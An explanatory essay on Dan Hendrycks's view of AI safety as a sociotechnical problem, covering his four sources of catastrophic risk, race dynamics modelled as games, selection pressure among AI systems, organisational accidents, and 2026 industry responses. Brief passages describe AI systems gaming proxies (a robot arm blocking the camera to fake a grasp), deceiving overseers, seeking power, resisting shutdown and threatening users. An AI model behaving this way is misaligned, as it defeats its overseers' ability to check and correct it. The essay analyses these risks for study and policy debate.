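# Dan Hendrycks's view of AI safety as a sociotechnical problem

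## What Hendrycks claims and what "sociotechnical" means

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. He argues that AI could cause catastrophic harm to very large numbers of people through competition between companies or states and through failures in the organisations that build it, as well as through flaws in the AI systems themselves. He therefore calls AI safety a sociotechnical problem. Much AI safety research focuses on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. If Hendrycks is right, a catastrophe could happen even if AI systems were well aligned.

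Hendrycks received his doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Machine-learning researchers know him for GELU, a mathematical function used in many neural networks, and for MMLU, an exam covering many subjects that became one of the standard tests for language models. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) after finishing his doctorate. It had a little over a dozen employees in 2023, according to TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, and in May of that year it published a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CAIS also pays for a good deal of technical research. It reported in its review of 2024 that its computing cluster had supported 77 new papers that year.

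Hendrycks states his position most fully in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It went online in 2024, and CRC Press's print edition is dated 2025. He wrote it for students from any background, and he complains in the introduction that most people think about AI risk with "largely implicit conceptual models". He wants to replace these with explicit ones from engineering, economics, biology and the study of complex systems.

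A free online course accompanies the book. CAIS counted 240 participants in the first session, in autumn 2024, and announced in its newsletter, *The Transition*, that a second would run from 19 February to 9 May 2025. A shorter, updated version in three modules appeared on Coursera in 2026. On the *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* website (2024), Hendrycks describes safety as "more than just a machine learning problem".

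### A word from organisation theory

The term "sociotechnical" comes from organisational research of the early 1950s. Eric Trist and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines where new machinery had broken up the miners' small teams. They concluded that nobody could judge the machinery without considering how the work around it was organised.

In the book, Hendrycks quotes a similar definition of sociotechnical theory as a way of viewing organisations that emphasises "the interrelatedness of the functioning of the social and technological subsystems of the organization", and also the organisation's relation to its environment. Applying this to AI, he argues that comparing AI safety with the safety of a rocket or a computer program can mislead, because many different human organisations operate hazardous technologies, and the whole arrangement of people and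 machines has to be safe.

One of his examples shows how much this widens the subject. A company under pressure from rivals saves money on information security. Someone steals or leaks one of its AI systems, and a malicious group uses it to do harm. Each step depends on budgets, rivalry or intent. The stolen system may do exactly what its user asks, so better alignment in the narrow sense would not necessarily have prevented the harm.

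### Four sources of risk

Hendrycks sorts catastrophic risks by where they start, and assigns a type of cause to each.

| Source of risk | Meaning | Type of cause | Main chapter in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to cause devastation on a large scale | Intentional | 8, Governance |
| AI race | Competitive pressure drives people to deploy AI unsafely, though this is in nobody's interest | Environmental or structural | 7, Collective Action Problems |
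| Organizational risks | Accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations developing them | Accidental | 4, Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of a technology more intelligent than they are | Internal | 3, Single-Agent Safety |

He says the risks and chapters match only loosely. Chapter 5, on complex systems, also applies to organizational risks, and Chapter 6, on which values to build into AI systems, applies to several of the sources of risk.

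Hendrycks illustrates malicious use with the Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose 1995 poison attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. He fears that AI will give such groups access to far deadlier weapons. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. A single group is enough to cause this kind of harm. If many laboratories could release a risky system and only one thinks release worthwhile, its decision still exposes everyone to the risk.

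Rogue AIs are the part of the scheme closest to what alignment researchers usually worry about. A system may pursue a flawed measure of what people wanted (proxy gaming), its goals may shift over time, it may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or it may deceive the people who check it. In one case, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball so that it looked like it was grasping the ball.

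The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests, as the case for worrying about rogue AIs best shows. Hendrycks reduces it to three premises: there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which companies may still find attractive to deploy; and some of the imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans. The incentives to build agents are social, and so is the temptation to deploy imperfectly controlled ones, which he attributes partly to competition. Only the rest of the argument concerns what happens inside the AI system. The label "internal" therefore describes where the final failure occurs, even though much of what leads to it happens outside the system.

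The scheme comes from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), and the book's first chapter follows that paper closely, often word for word. The paper proposes remedies for each source of risk. Those for malicious use include better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. Those for races include regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Rogue AIs are the only source for which Hendrycks and colleagues mainly offer research directions, and they remark that these problems "are more technical than the first three sources of risk". Three of the four sources are therefore mostly about people, though this count doesn't measure how much danger each one holds.

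### What Hendrycks has said in so many words

People summarize Hendrycks's view as the claim that AI safety is "sociotechnical rather than purely technical". The closest statement in his own writing is in the 2023 paper's appendix of frequently asked questions. In response to a question about whether many AI researchers are already working on safety, Hendrycks and colleagues answer that only about 2 percent of papers at the leading machine-learning venues are relevant to safety. They then write, "AI safety is a sociotechnical problem, not just a technical problem." The summary is a fair paraphrase as long as readers notice the word "purely", since the original wording adds to the technical side of the problem without diminishing it.

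Hendrycks had used the word some months earlier in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to technical researchers on 26 February 2023. He called the subject "a pretty complicated sociotechnical problem" and advised against looking for one airtight solution. He said that the problem touches so many parts of society that he was suspicious of any talk of "solving" alignment, and that nobody would settle it alone, as a great mathematician might.

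Hendrycks also thought people used the word "alignment" in too many senses. Sometimes it means getting a system to satisfy stated preferences, which easily turns into what he called business alignment, since customers can prefer cleverer answers or better code. Sometimes it is a new name for AI safety. He preferred what researchers call intent alignment, in which a system tries to do what people want. In that sense, alignment is one of several parts of safety. It makes the model itself less hazardous, while robustness helps a system withstand hazards and monitoring helps people spot them.

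This division goes back at least to 2021, when Hendrycks and three co-authors published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page summarizes the paper's problems as robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means reducing the hazards of deployment. The same four terms head the main sections of Chapter 3 of the book. In that chapter, systemic safety includes using AI to find security flaws in software before attackers do and to detect epidemics early.

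David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who later endorsed the book, used similar wording in a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, saying that "AI safety is not purely a technical problem" (Krueger, 2023). He gave two economic reasons: safety is expensive, and when it means avoiding human extinction it is a common good, so no single developer has a proper incentive to pay for enough of it.

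### Three claims in one slogan

"AI safety is a sociotechnical problem" can carry at least three claims, and the evidence that Hendrycks holds them is uneven.

The most modest claim is that some causes of AI catastrophe are social. Hendrycks plainly believes this. The four sources depend on it, and so does the structure of the book, whose longest chapter, at more than 80 pages, covers collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

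The evidence that Hendrycks holds a stronger view, that social causes are the larger danger, is thinner and comes mainly from one spoken remark. Answering a question after the February 2023 talk, he said that competitive pressures "dominate the analysis for how safe things will actually go", and marked this as his personal view. He has been more guarded in print. The 2023 paper says only that the more mundane sources of risk "may be equally severe" as the dramatic ones, and the book's opening overview lists the four sources without ranking them. The talk is therefore the source to cite for the stronger claim.

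Hendrycks seems to want total effort on AI safety to grow and work on institutions to have a bigger share of it, rather than to move effort away from technical work. He comes closest to calling for such a move in the book's first chapter, where he writes that work on existential risk, the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, has historically favoured targeted measures such as technical research on controlling AI, "but the time has come for broad interventions". But he ends the same chapter by asking for more investment in research on control, the paper deplores how few researchers work on safety at all, and the book gives some 60 pages to the safety of individual AI systems. His talk, too, was mostly a list of technical problems that he wanted the audience to take up. How a funder with a fixed budget should divide the money remains open.

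The claim about danger and the claim about effort do not imply each other. If competition is the main danger but governments will not restrain it whatever anyone writes, a researcher might do more good by building better monitoring tools. And even if most of the danger lay inside the models, regulation could still be the easiest way to get companies to look for it.

### The same word in AI ethics

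AI ethics researchers also call safety sociotechnical, for their own reasons. They use the word primarily to draw attention to current harms, the labour behind AI systems and who holds power over them. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* lists "organizational bureaucracy, human labor, social conventions, and power" as the social forces that shape how safe a technology is. Hendrycks could accept every item. Bureaucracy is close to his organizational risks, but labour has no comparable place in his four sources of risk, and the list omits competition between developers, which is prominent in his account.

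Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson brought the ethical version to a wide scientific audience with *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and held that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?*, written for the general public, lists exploitative labour practices, misappropriated data and ecological damage among the neglected issues, and argues that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place".

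Lazar also helped to organise a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 that brought the two groups together. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) recorded considerable common ground. The most interesting part is a mathematical result that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT had proved with Simon Zhuang and presented at the workshop. It concerns a person who cares about several independent features of the world and a machine that optimises a proxy covering only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Under mild assumptions, the machine eventually lowers the value of the features the proxy omits in order to raise those it includes, and the result becomes arbitrarily bad for the person.

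Safety researchers usually read this as a warning about powerful systems with imperfect goals, a worry Hendrycks classes as proxy gaming. Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics but turned this standard argument for technical safety into one about inclusion. In his interpretation, each feature stands for what a different person cares about. The proof then implies that the people whom the designers leave out don't just miss the benefits but end up worse off than before. Some in the audience doubted how well this carries over to real systems, since the conclusion may fail when the features are not independent.

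Other speakers asked whose wishes a model follows in practice. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford discussed the cheap labour that AI developers draw from the Global South, and argued that power shapes even what counts as a risk. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that the usual picture of alignment assumes a single set of human wants, although people disagree politically and philosophically about what they want.

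Some of the criticism from this side does not apply to Hendrycks, because he agrees with it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) attacks rhetoric that presents safety as a purely technical process, and a post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute says that safety is a human problem "to be wisely managed". The criticism that does apply to him concerns the harms he selects and the people he pictures making the decisions. His remedies mostly address governments, companies and laboratories, whereas Png wanted the affected communities to state their own goals for AI.

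### Leaving present harms aside

In the book's introduction, Hendrycks says that many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, are "already well-addressed by others". He therefore concentrates on new dangers from advanced systems, which are large, sometimes irreversible, and beyond what societies are prepared to face. The book still covers some present harms, with about ten pages on bias and fairness and a further section on inequality in Chapter 6.

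*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says that people should weigh all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without "drawing arbitrary distinctions between them". This principle can support an objection to the textbook. The objection would be weak if it were only about the book's scope, because authors must leave things out and a division of labour is a respectable reason to do so. It is stronger against the book's use of the word "safety", because a student who learns the subject from it may think that a wrongly denied loan or a leaked medical file belongs to some other field.

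In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had answered a related worry, that attention to catastrophe would distract from today's problems. They replied that societies can work on both at once, as medicine works on many diseases, and that the problems are connected. Mass surveillance, for example, is a harm now and could later help to make a totalitarian regime permanent. In the book, Hendrycks goes further and warns that ignoring ongoing harms normalises them and lets societies drift into danger. This is a good argument, but it is in tension with his decision to leave so many of those harms to others. His account of catastrophe depends on how companies behave, and in these cases one can already observe how a company behaves when its product hurts people.

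## How competition could lead companies and states to accept catastrophic risk

Hendrycks ranks competition higher as a risk than the book's opening overview suggests. Later in the same chapter, after discussing military and corporate races, he writes that a failure to end such races by agreement "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". He made a similar point less clearly in his February 2023 talk.

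The sentence begins "It is our view", and that is a fair description. Hendrycks puts no probabilities on the four sources and does not compare them, so the ranking is a judgement. What he argues for at length is the weaker claim that competition can push even careful people into catastrophic risks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and states expect to gain a great deal from having powerful AI before their rivals, and fear what will happen if they get it later.
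2. Safety costs time and money, so a developer that takes more care than its rivals falls behind them.
3. The winner keeps most of the gain from speed, while everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe.
4. Each party therefore does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them understand the danger.
5. Unless something changes these incentives, the parties will together run risks that none of them would have chosen.

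Hendrycks supports the second step with examples from industrial history. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to bring out the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. To compete with Airbus, Boeing rushed an updated airliner to market with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, before a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984.

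These cases show that competition can make established firms less safe, but not that it is more likely than malicious use or rogue AI to cause extinction. Hendrycks also describes disasters, such as Chernobyl, that happened with little competition. His evidence from AI is weaker. When Microsoft launched an AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting, and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users.

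### The prisoner's dilemma with two developers

The fourth step comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept silent.

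The table below applies the book's numbers, which are years in prison, to two AI developers, A and B. Each cell gives A's loss and then B's, in arbitrary units.

| | Developer B takes care | Developer B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A takes care** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **Developer A races** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B takes care, A loses 1 by taking care and nothing by racing. If B races, A loses 8 by taking care and only 3 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and lose 3 each, although they would have lost only 1 each if both had taken care. Hendrycks sees this pattern in the release of chatbots. Some companies held theirs back for fear of spreading misinformation, others released theirs and won attention and investment, and the cautious companies then hurried to catch up.

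The table also shows what a regulator could do. Suppose it imposes a penalty of 3 on any developer that races. A developer that races alone now loses 3, so if its rival takes care, it does best to take care too. But if both race, each loses 6, and a developer that stopped alone would lose 8, so mutual racing is also stable. Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, and which outcome occurs depends on whether the players trust each other. On these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 5 to make taking care the better choice whatever the rival did.

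Repetition can help players cooperate even without a regulator, because those who expect to meet again can punish a betrayal. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, a strategy called tit-for-tat often won. It cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. But cooperation unravels when players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both players betray each other. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This is a particular worry with AI, because a developer that expected the first self-improving system to settle the contest for good would see the coming round as the last.

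Hendrycks also models competition between companies as a kind of auction. Each competitor bids the probability of catastrophe it will tolerate, the highest bidder wins the prize, and everyone bears the risk. If two competitors are equally well informed and a catastrophe would be as bad as the prize is good, the bidding reaches a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. He calls this a toy model, and the figure follows from its assumptions. A more general point is that the race favours overconfidence, because a company that underestimates the danger will outbid one that judges it correctly.

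### A 10 percent risk of extinction against a 99 percent risk of defeat

States also race out of fear. When one country arms itself for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms itself too. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. He says rational leaders may accept the risk of extinction.

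A simple calculation illustrates when companies and states would accept catastrophic risk. Let *D* be the harm a leader sees in defeat and *E* the harm in extinction, and suppose racing removes the danger of defeat.

- Expected harm from holding back: 0.99 × *D*
- Expected harm from racing: 0.10 × *E*

Based on these two figures alone, racing looks rational whenever *E* is less than 9.9 times *D*. A leader who cares about all of humanity, including later generations, would surely consider extinction far worse than that, but one who thinks only of the nation and expects defeat to destroy it might not.

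The result also assumes that racing works. If the rival races too, and the leader still faces an overall 50 percent chance of defeat, the threshold falls from 9.9 to 4.9. Hendrycks stresses that nobody gains much of an advantage in an arms race, which weakens even the selfish case for racing. He does not cite a leader who faced odds like these. His closest example is President Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

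In a second illustration, two states each run an independent 10 percent risk of extinction, and each leader leaves out the risk the other creates. The chance that neither causes extinction is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the combined risk is 19 percent, though neither leader chose more than 10. Real risks may not be independent, because two systems can together create a danger that neither would pose alone. Hendrycks describes a "flash war", in which one side's automated defences mistake a fault for an attack and the other side's automated defences retaliate before any human can step in.

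### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks also describes the race as a case of natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all of them. Many developers build systems with different features. They base new models on their most successful existing ones and imitate their rivals' models. Some systems spread faster because they work more independently, replace more labour, or are harder to switch off.

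Hendrycks calls traits "selfish" if they expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. These traits don't require malicious intent. A system that does a job so cheaply that its owner dismisses the staff counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a human being. So does a system so embedded in a power grid that nobody dares to turn it off. He also compares a system that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options, and more companies will want it if it earns more money.

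This definition is so wide that a power loom would meet the part about jobs. Evidence that markets favour selfish AI in this sense therefore does not yet show that they favour deception or resistance to shutdown, which the catastrophic conclusion requires. The example about the law comes closest to providing that evidence, but it assumes that courts and customers rarely find out.

Hendrycks's main example is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to be free of the need to make money. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise capital and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff later left and founded Anthropic, which concentrated on safety research until it, too, became convinced that it had to sell products. Hendrycks concludes that the values of such employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary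 pressures". The example supports the race argument well, because both organisations changed course to survive. It is much weaker evidence of selection among AI systems, because it doesn't show any model's traits spreading.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object, in *The Selfish Machine?*, that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than evolution in the wild. Lewontin's conditions may hold, but people with foresight do the selecting, and they can select for obedience. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to formalise his argument, allows for this. It splits the change in a trait's average into one part that depends on which individuals leave more copies and another that depends on how offspring differ from their parents. Developers can use the second part to counteract the first by training an unwanted trait out of each new model.

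Hendrycks replies that if unselfish systems are clearly less competitive, some developer will choose selfish ones. He also argues that AI systems will take over more of the design of their successors. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger, so the disagreement is largely about how long people will control the selection. Events have moved closer to what Hendrycks predicts. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

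### Whether the market can reward caution

Competition may also push companies towards safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

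He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues further that by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Anthropic induces others to race there too.

Customers also reward the kinds of safety they can see. A bank will notice if a model invents figures, but it cannot detect a small chance that the model's successor will cause a catastrophe, and it would bear only a tiny part of the loss. Krueger had this problem in mind when he called safety a common good. The market may well produce reliable products and still spend too little on preventing the rare disasters that concern Hendrycks.

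### What the companies said and did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it the next day. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

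Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes comments from signatories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", which is almost exactly Hendrycks's auction model. An early count put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz found that one leading developer was missing, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the company Hendrycks had advised.

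The letter is good evidence that people inside the race feel unable to stop alone. The signatories are a self-selected minority, and it is convenient for a company to blame its rivals for its own speed, but they include people who make the decisions. Their words fit a stag hunt better than the classic prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player wants to race even when the other holds back, whereas these employees want the means to slow down together. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a race to superintelligence is as dangerous as the racers' own assumptions imply, each state gains by holding back as long as the other does, but the states lack the trust to do so.

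If that is right, mutual restraint could last once it had begun. There was some sign of this in September, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would do the same, in a response quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

The best reply is that such promises mean little until someone can check them. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. This wording leaves OpenAI much room to decide which rivals qualify. Outside evaluators are a more serious proposal because they could verify what a company does, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei,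 2026) calls them the key step for that reason.

Anthropic then tested the premise more directly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). A leading company can evidently slow down a little on its own, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

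But as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law that would also bind the company's competitors, about four to six times as long. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so competition may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect from Hendrycks's argument, and it gives a rough idea of how much caution a company will adopt alone.

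Critics thought even this was too generous to Anthropic. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the new offer amounts to slowing to 85. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial incentives drive the race but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace; a shared limit can protect the leader's position as well as the public.

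### Hendrycks's remedies, from regulation to a pause

Hendrycks bases the book's remedies on the payoff table. Regulation can make reckless development less profitable, and agreements between states can make restraint less dangerous for each of them. Both depend on rivals respecting an authority or a treaty.

In March 2025, Hendrycks proposed a harsher approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers deter attack. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by a covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It doesn't depend on trust between states, because the threat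 of sabotage makes racing less likely to succeed. But states would have to detect which projects are bids for dominance and avoid starting a war over projects that are not.

Hendrycks and his two coauthors argued that a voluntary moratorium was unlikely to succeed because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and no state could verify that the others were complying.

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, however, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He also thought the US midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss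 a pause openly.

His proposal would leave much of the industry running. It exempts narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile they would make those models more reliable, close security holes in them and help repair critical infrastructure.

Amodei rejects any pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. His last reason resembles a doubt that Hendrycks and his co-authors raised in 2025. An American law could bind even unwilling American companies, but it would not bind China.

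Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". One reply, suggested by the limits of Hendrycks's proposal, is that inspectors could watch the small number of sites capable of the largest training runs without watching everyone who owns a computer, because those runs need enormous data centres with specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. This reply becomes weaker as a pause goes on, because improved methods will let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power. A government would then have to monitor more and smaller sites or let the pause lose its effect.

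## Why accidents depend on organisations as well as models

AI accidents would still happen without an AI race. Hendrycks argues that an organisation can cause a catastrophe even without rivals or enemies, and that people who look only for a broken part will often miss the cause, because a system can fail even when every part works as its designers intended.

His clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in 1999. The spacecraft had thrusters to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to signal touchdown, when the software would switch the thrusters off. It crashed, most probably because the sensors registered a landing when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software switched off the thrusters too early. NASA never recovered the craft to confirm this. The failure could have happened without a faulty component, because the engineers had not foreseen how unfolding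 the legs would affect the sensors.

Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying up the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training encouraged the opposite of what they wanted. Overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The reversed sign was a simple bug, but the long delay in catching it had more to do with how the laboratory organised its work.

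### Spilled drinks and the blunt end

Hendrycks explains the difference with the example of an event planner whose guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded venue. Hiring a bigger room or inviting fewer people would work better than asking the guests who spilled drinks last time to be more careful, because in a packed room other guests will soon bump into each other. Safety engineers call the place where the collisions happen the "sharp end" of the system, and the conditions that make collisions likely, such as crowding, the "blunt end".

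He lists six blunt-end conditions, or systemic factors, that can change the chance of many different accidents.

| Systemic factor | How it affects safety |
|---|---|
| Safety regulations | Governments or companies can require training, maintenance and other precautions |
| Social pressure | Public concern brings scrutiny, while indifference lets an organisation relax |
| Technosolutionism | People add a piece of technology and neglect the system around it |
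| Competitive pressure | Staff and managers cut corners to keep up with rivals |
| Safety costs | Precautions take money and time, and can make a product perform worse |
| Safety culture | Members of an organisation take safety more or less seriously, and act accordingly |

Safety measures can use a lot of computing power, which leaves a company with less for building or selling models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a recent figure.

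Hendrycks recommends many technical safeguards, and his warning against technosolutionism is about how people behave once they have them. A normally diligent operator may pay less attention after a machine takes over part of the job. If a laboratory installs an automatic monitor and then assigns fewer people to watch its models, it may gain much less safety than the monitor's test results suggest.

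Systemic factors can also weaken several safeguards at once. Engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that a danger that gets through one slice is likely to be stopped by another. Hendrycks suggests that each layer might remove about 90 percent of the remaining risk. Three such layers, working independently, would let through one danger in 1,000. But if a rushed launch leaves every safety team short of time, and each layer stops only 80 percent, eight dangers in 1,000 get through, even though no single team has become dramatically worse at its job.

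### Whether good management can prevent accidents

Hendrycks draws on two theories that disagree about how much an organisation can do to prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in more ways than anyone can predict, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag hung over a valve's position lights, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed.

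On this theory, extra safeguards can make a system less safe. A backup system adds interactions, and two monitors may show an operator contradictory instructions during an emergency.

Other researchers thought this view too pessimistic. They studied what they called high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Staff there report near misses and study them closely. They distrust simple explanations, watch operations continuously and practise for surprises, and even the most junior can raise an alarm.

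The theories conflict over whether such habits are enough when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. The record doesn't settle the matter, because some of the admired organisations have had several near misses, and the two sides can disagree about whether luck or precautions prevented accidents. Some of the examples may not test the theory. Air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers leave spare time between landings on the same runway, so a delay to one aircraft need not endanger the next.

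Perrow's theory seems to apply to AI more easily than the more optimistic theory does. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its outputs, and developers can copy a model almost instantly and connect it to many other systems. The organisations in the optimistic theory had advantages that AI companies lack. Their staff understood the technical processes almost completely, and those processes had stayed much the same for decades. Safety was also part of the business, since passengers would avoid an airline that kept crashing. An AI company replaces its main product within months and can profit from a model before its worst failures happen.

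But an AI company can adopt some of the same habits without fully understanding its models. It can give junior researchers the authority to stop a training run, and it can investigate near misses before anyone gets hurt. It can also loosen the coupling, for example by training models without an internet connection or releasing them to a few users first. Hendrycks takes a similar middle position. He expects accidents and wants organisations to concentrate on preventing them from becoming catastrophes.

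### Drift into failure

Organisations can also lose good habits slowly, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls drift into failure. For example, a developer might test each new model for six weeks, then cut this to five for an urgent release. If nothing goes wrong, the next release might get four weeks, and a later one three. Each cut seems small, and each release without an accident looks like evidence that the old rule was too strict. Meanwhile, other teams may have made their own cuts without anyone tracking the combined effect.

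Unsafe practices are hard to detect from inside a company because a lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If a practice causes a catastrophe once in 100 releases on average, a company has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten releases without one.

### The disaster risk equation

Hendrycks puts the technical and social sides of risk into a single formula:

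Risk = Σ *P*(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

The sum runs over every hazardous event *h*. Hendrycks explains the terms with the example of a slippery floor. Probability is the chance that someone walking on it will fall, and exposure depends on how many people walk there and how long the floor stays wet. Severity depends on how hard the floor is. Vulnerability depends on the person, since a fall is more likely to break fragile bones.

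Suppose an AI model performs a million tasks a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000, or 100 a month. Its engineers then halve the failure rate, but competition leads the company to deploy the model three times as widely, so it now makes 150 dangerous mistakes a month. If severity and vulnerability have not changed, the risk in the formula is ½ × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. The improvement may even have caused some of the increase, because customers give more work to a model they trust.

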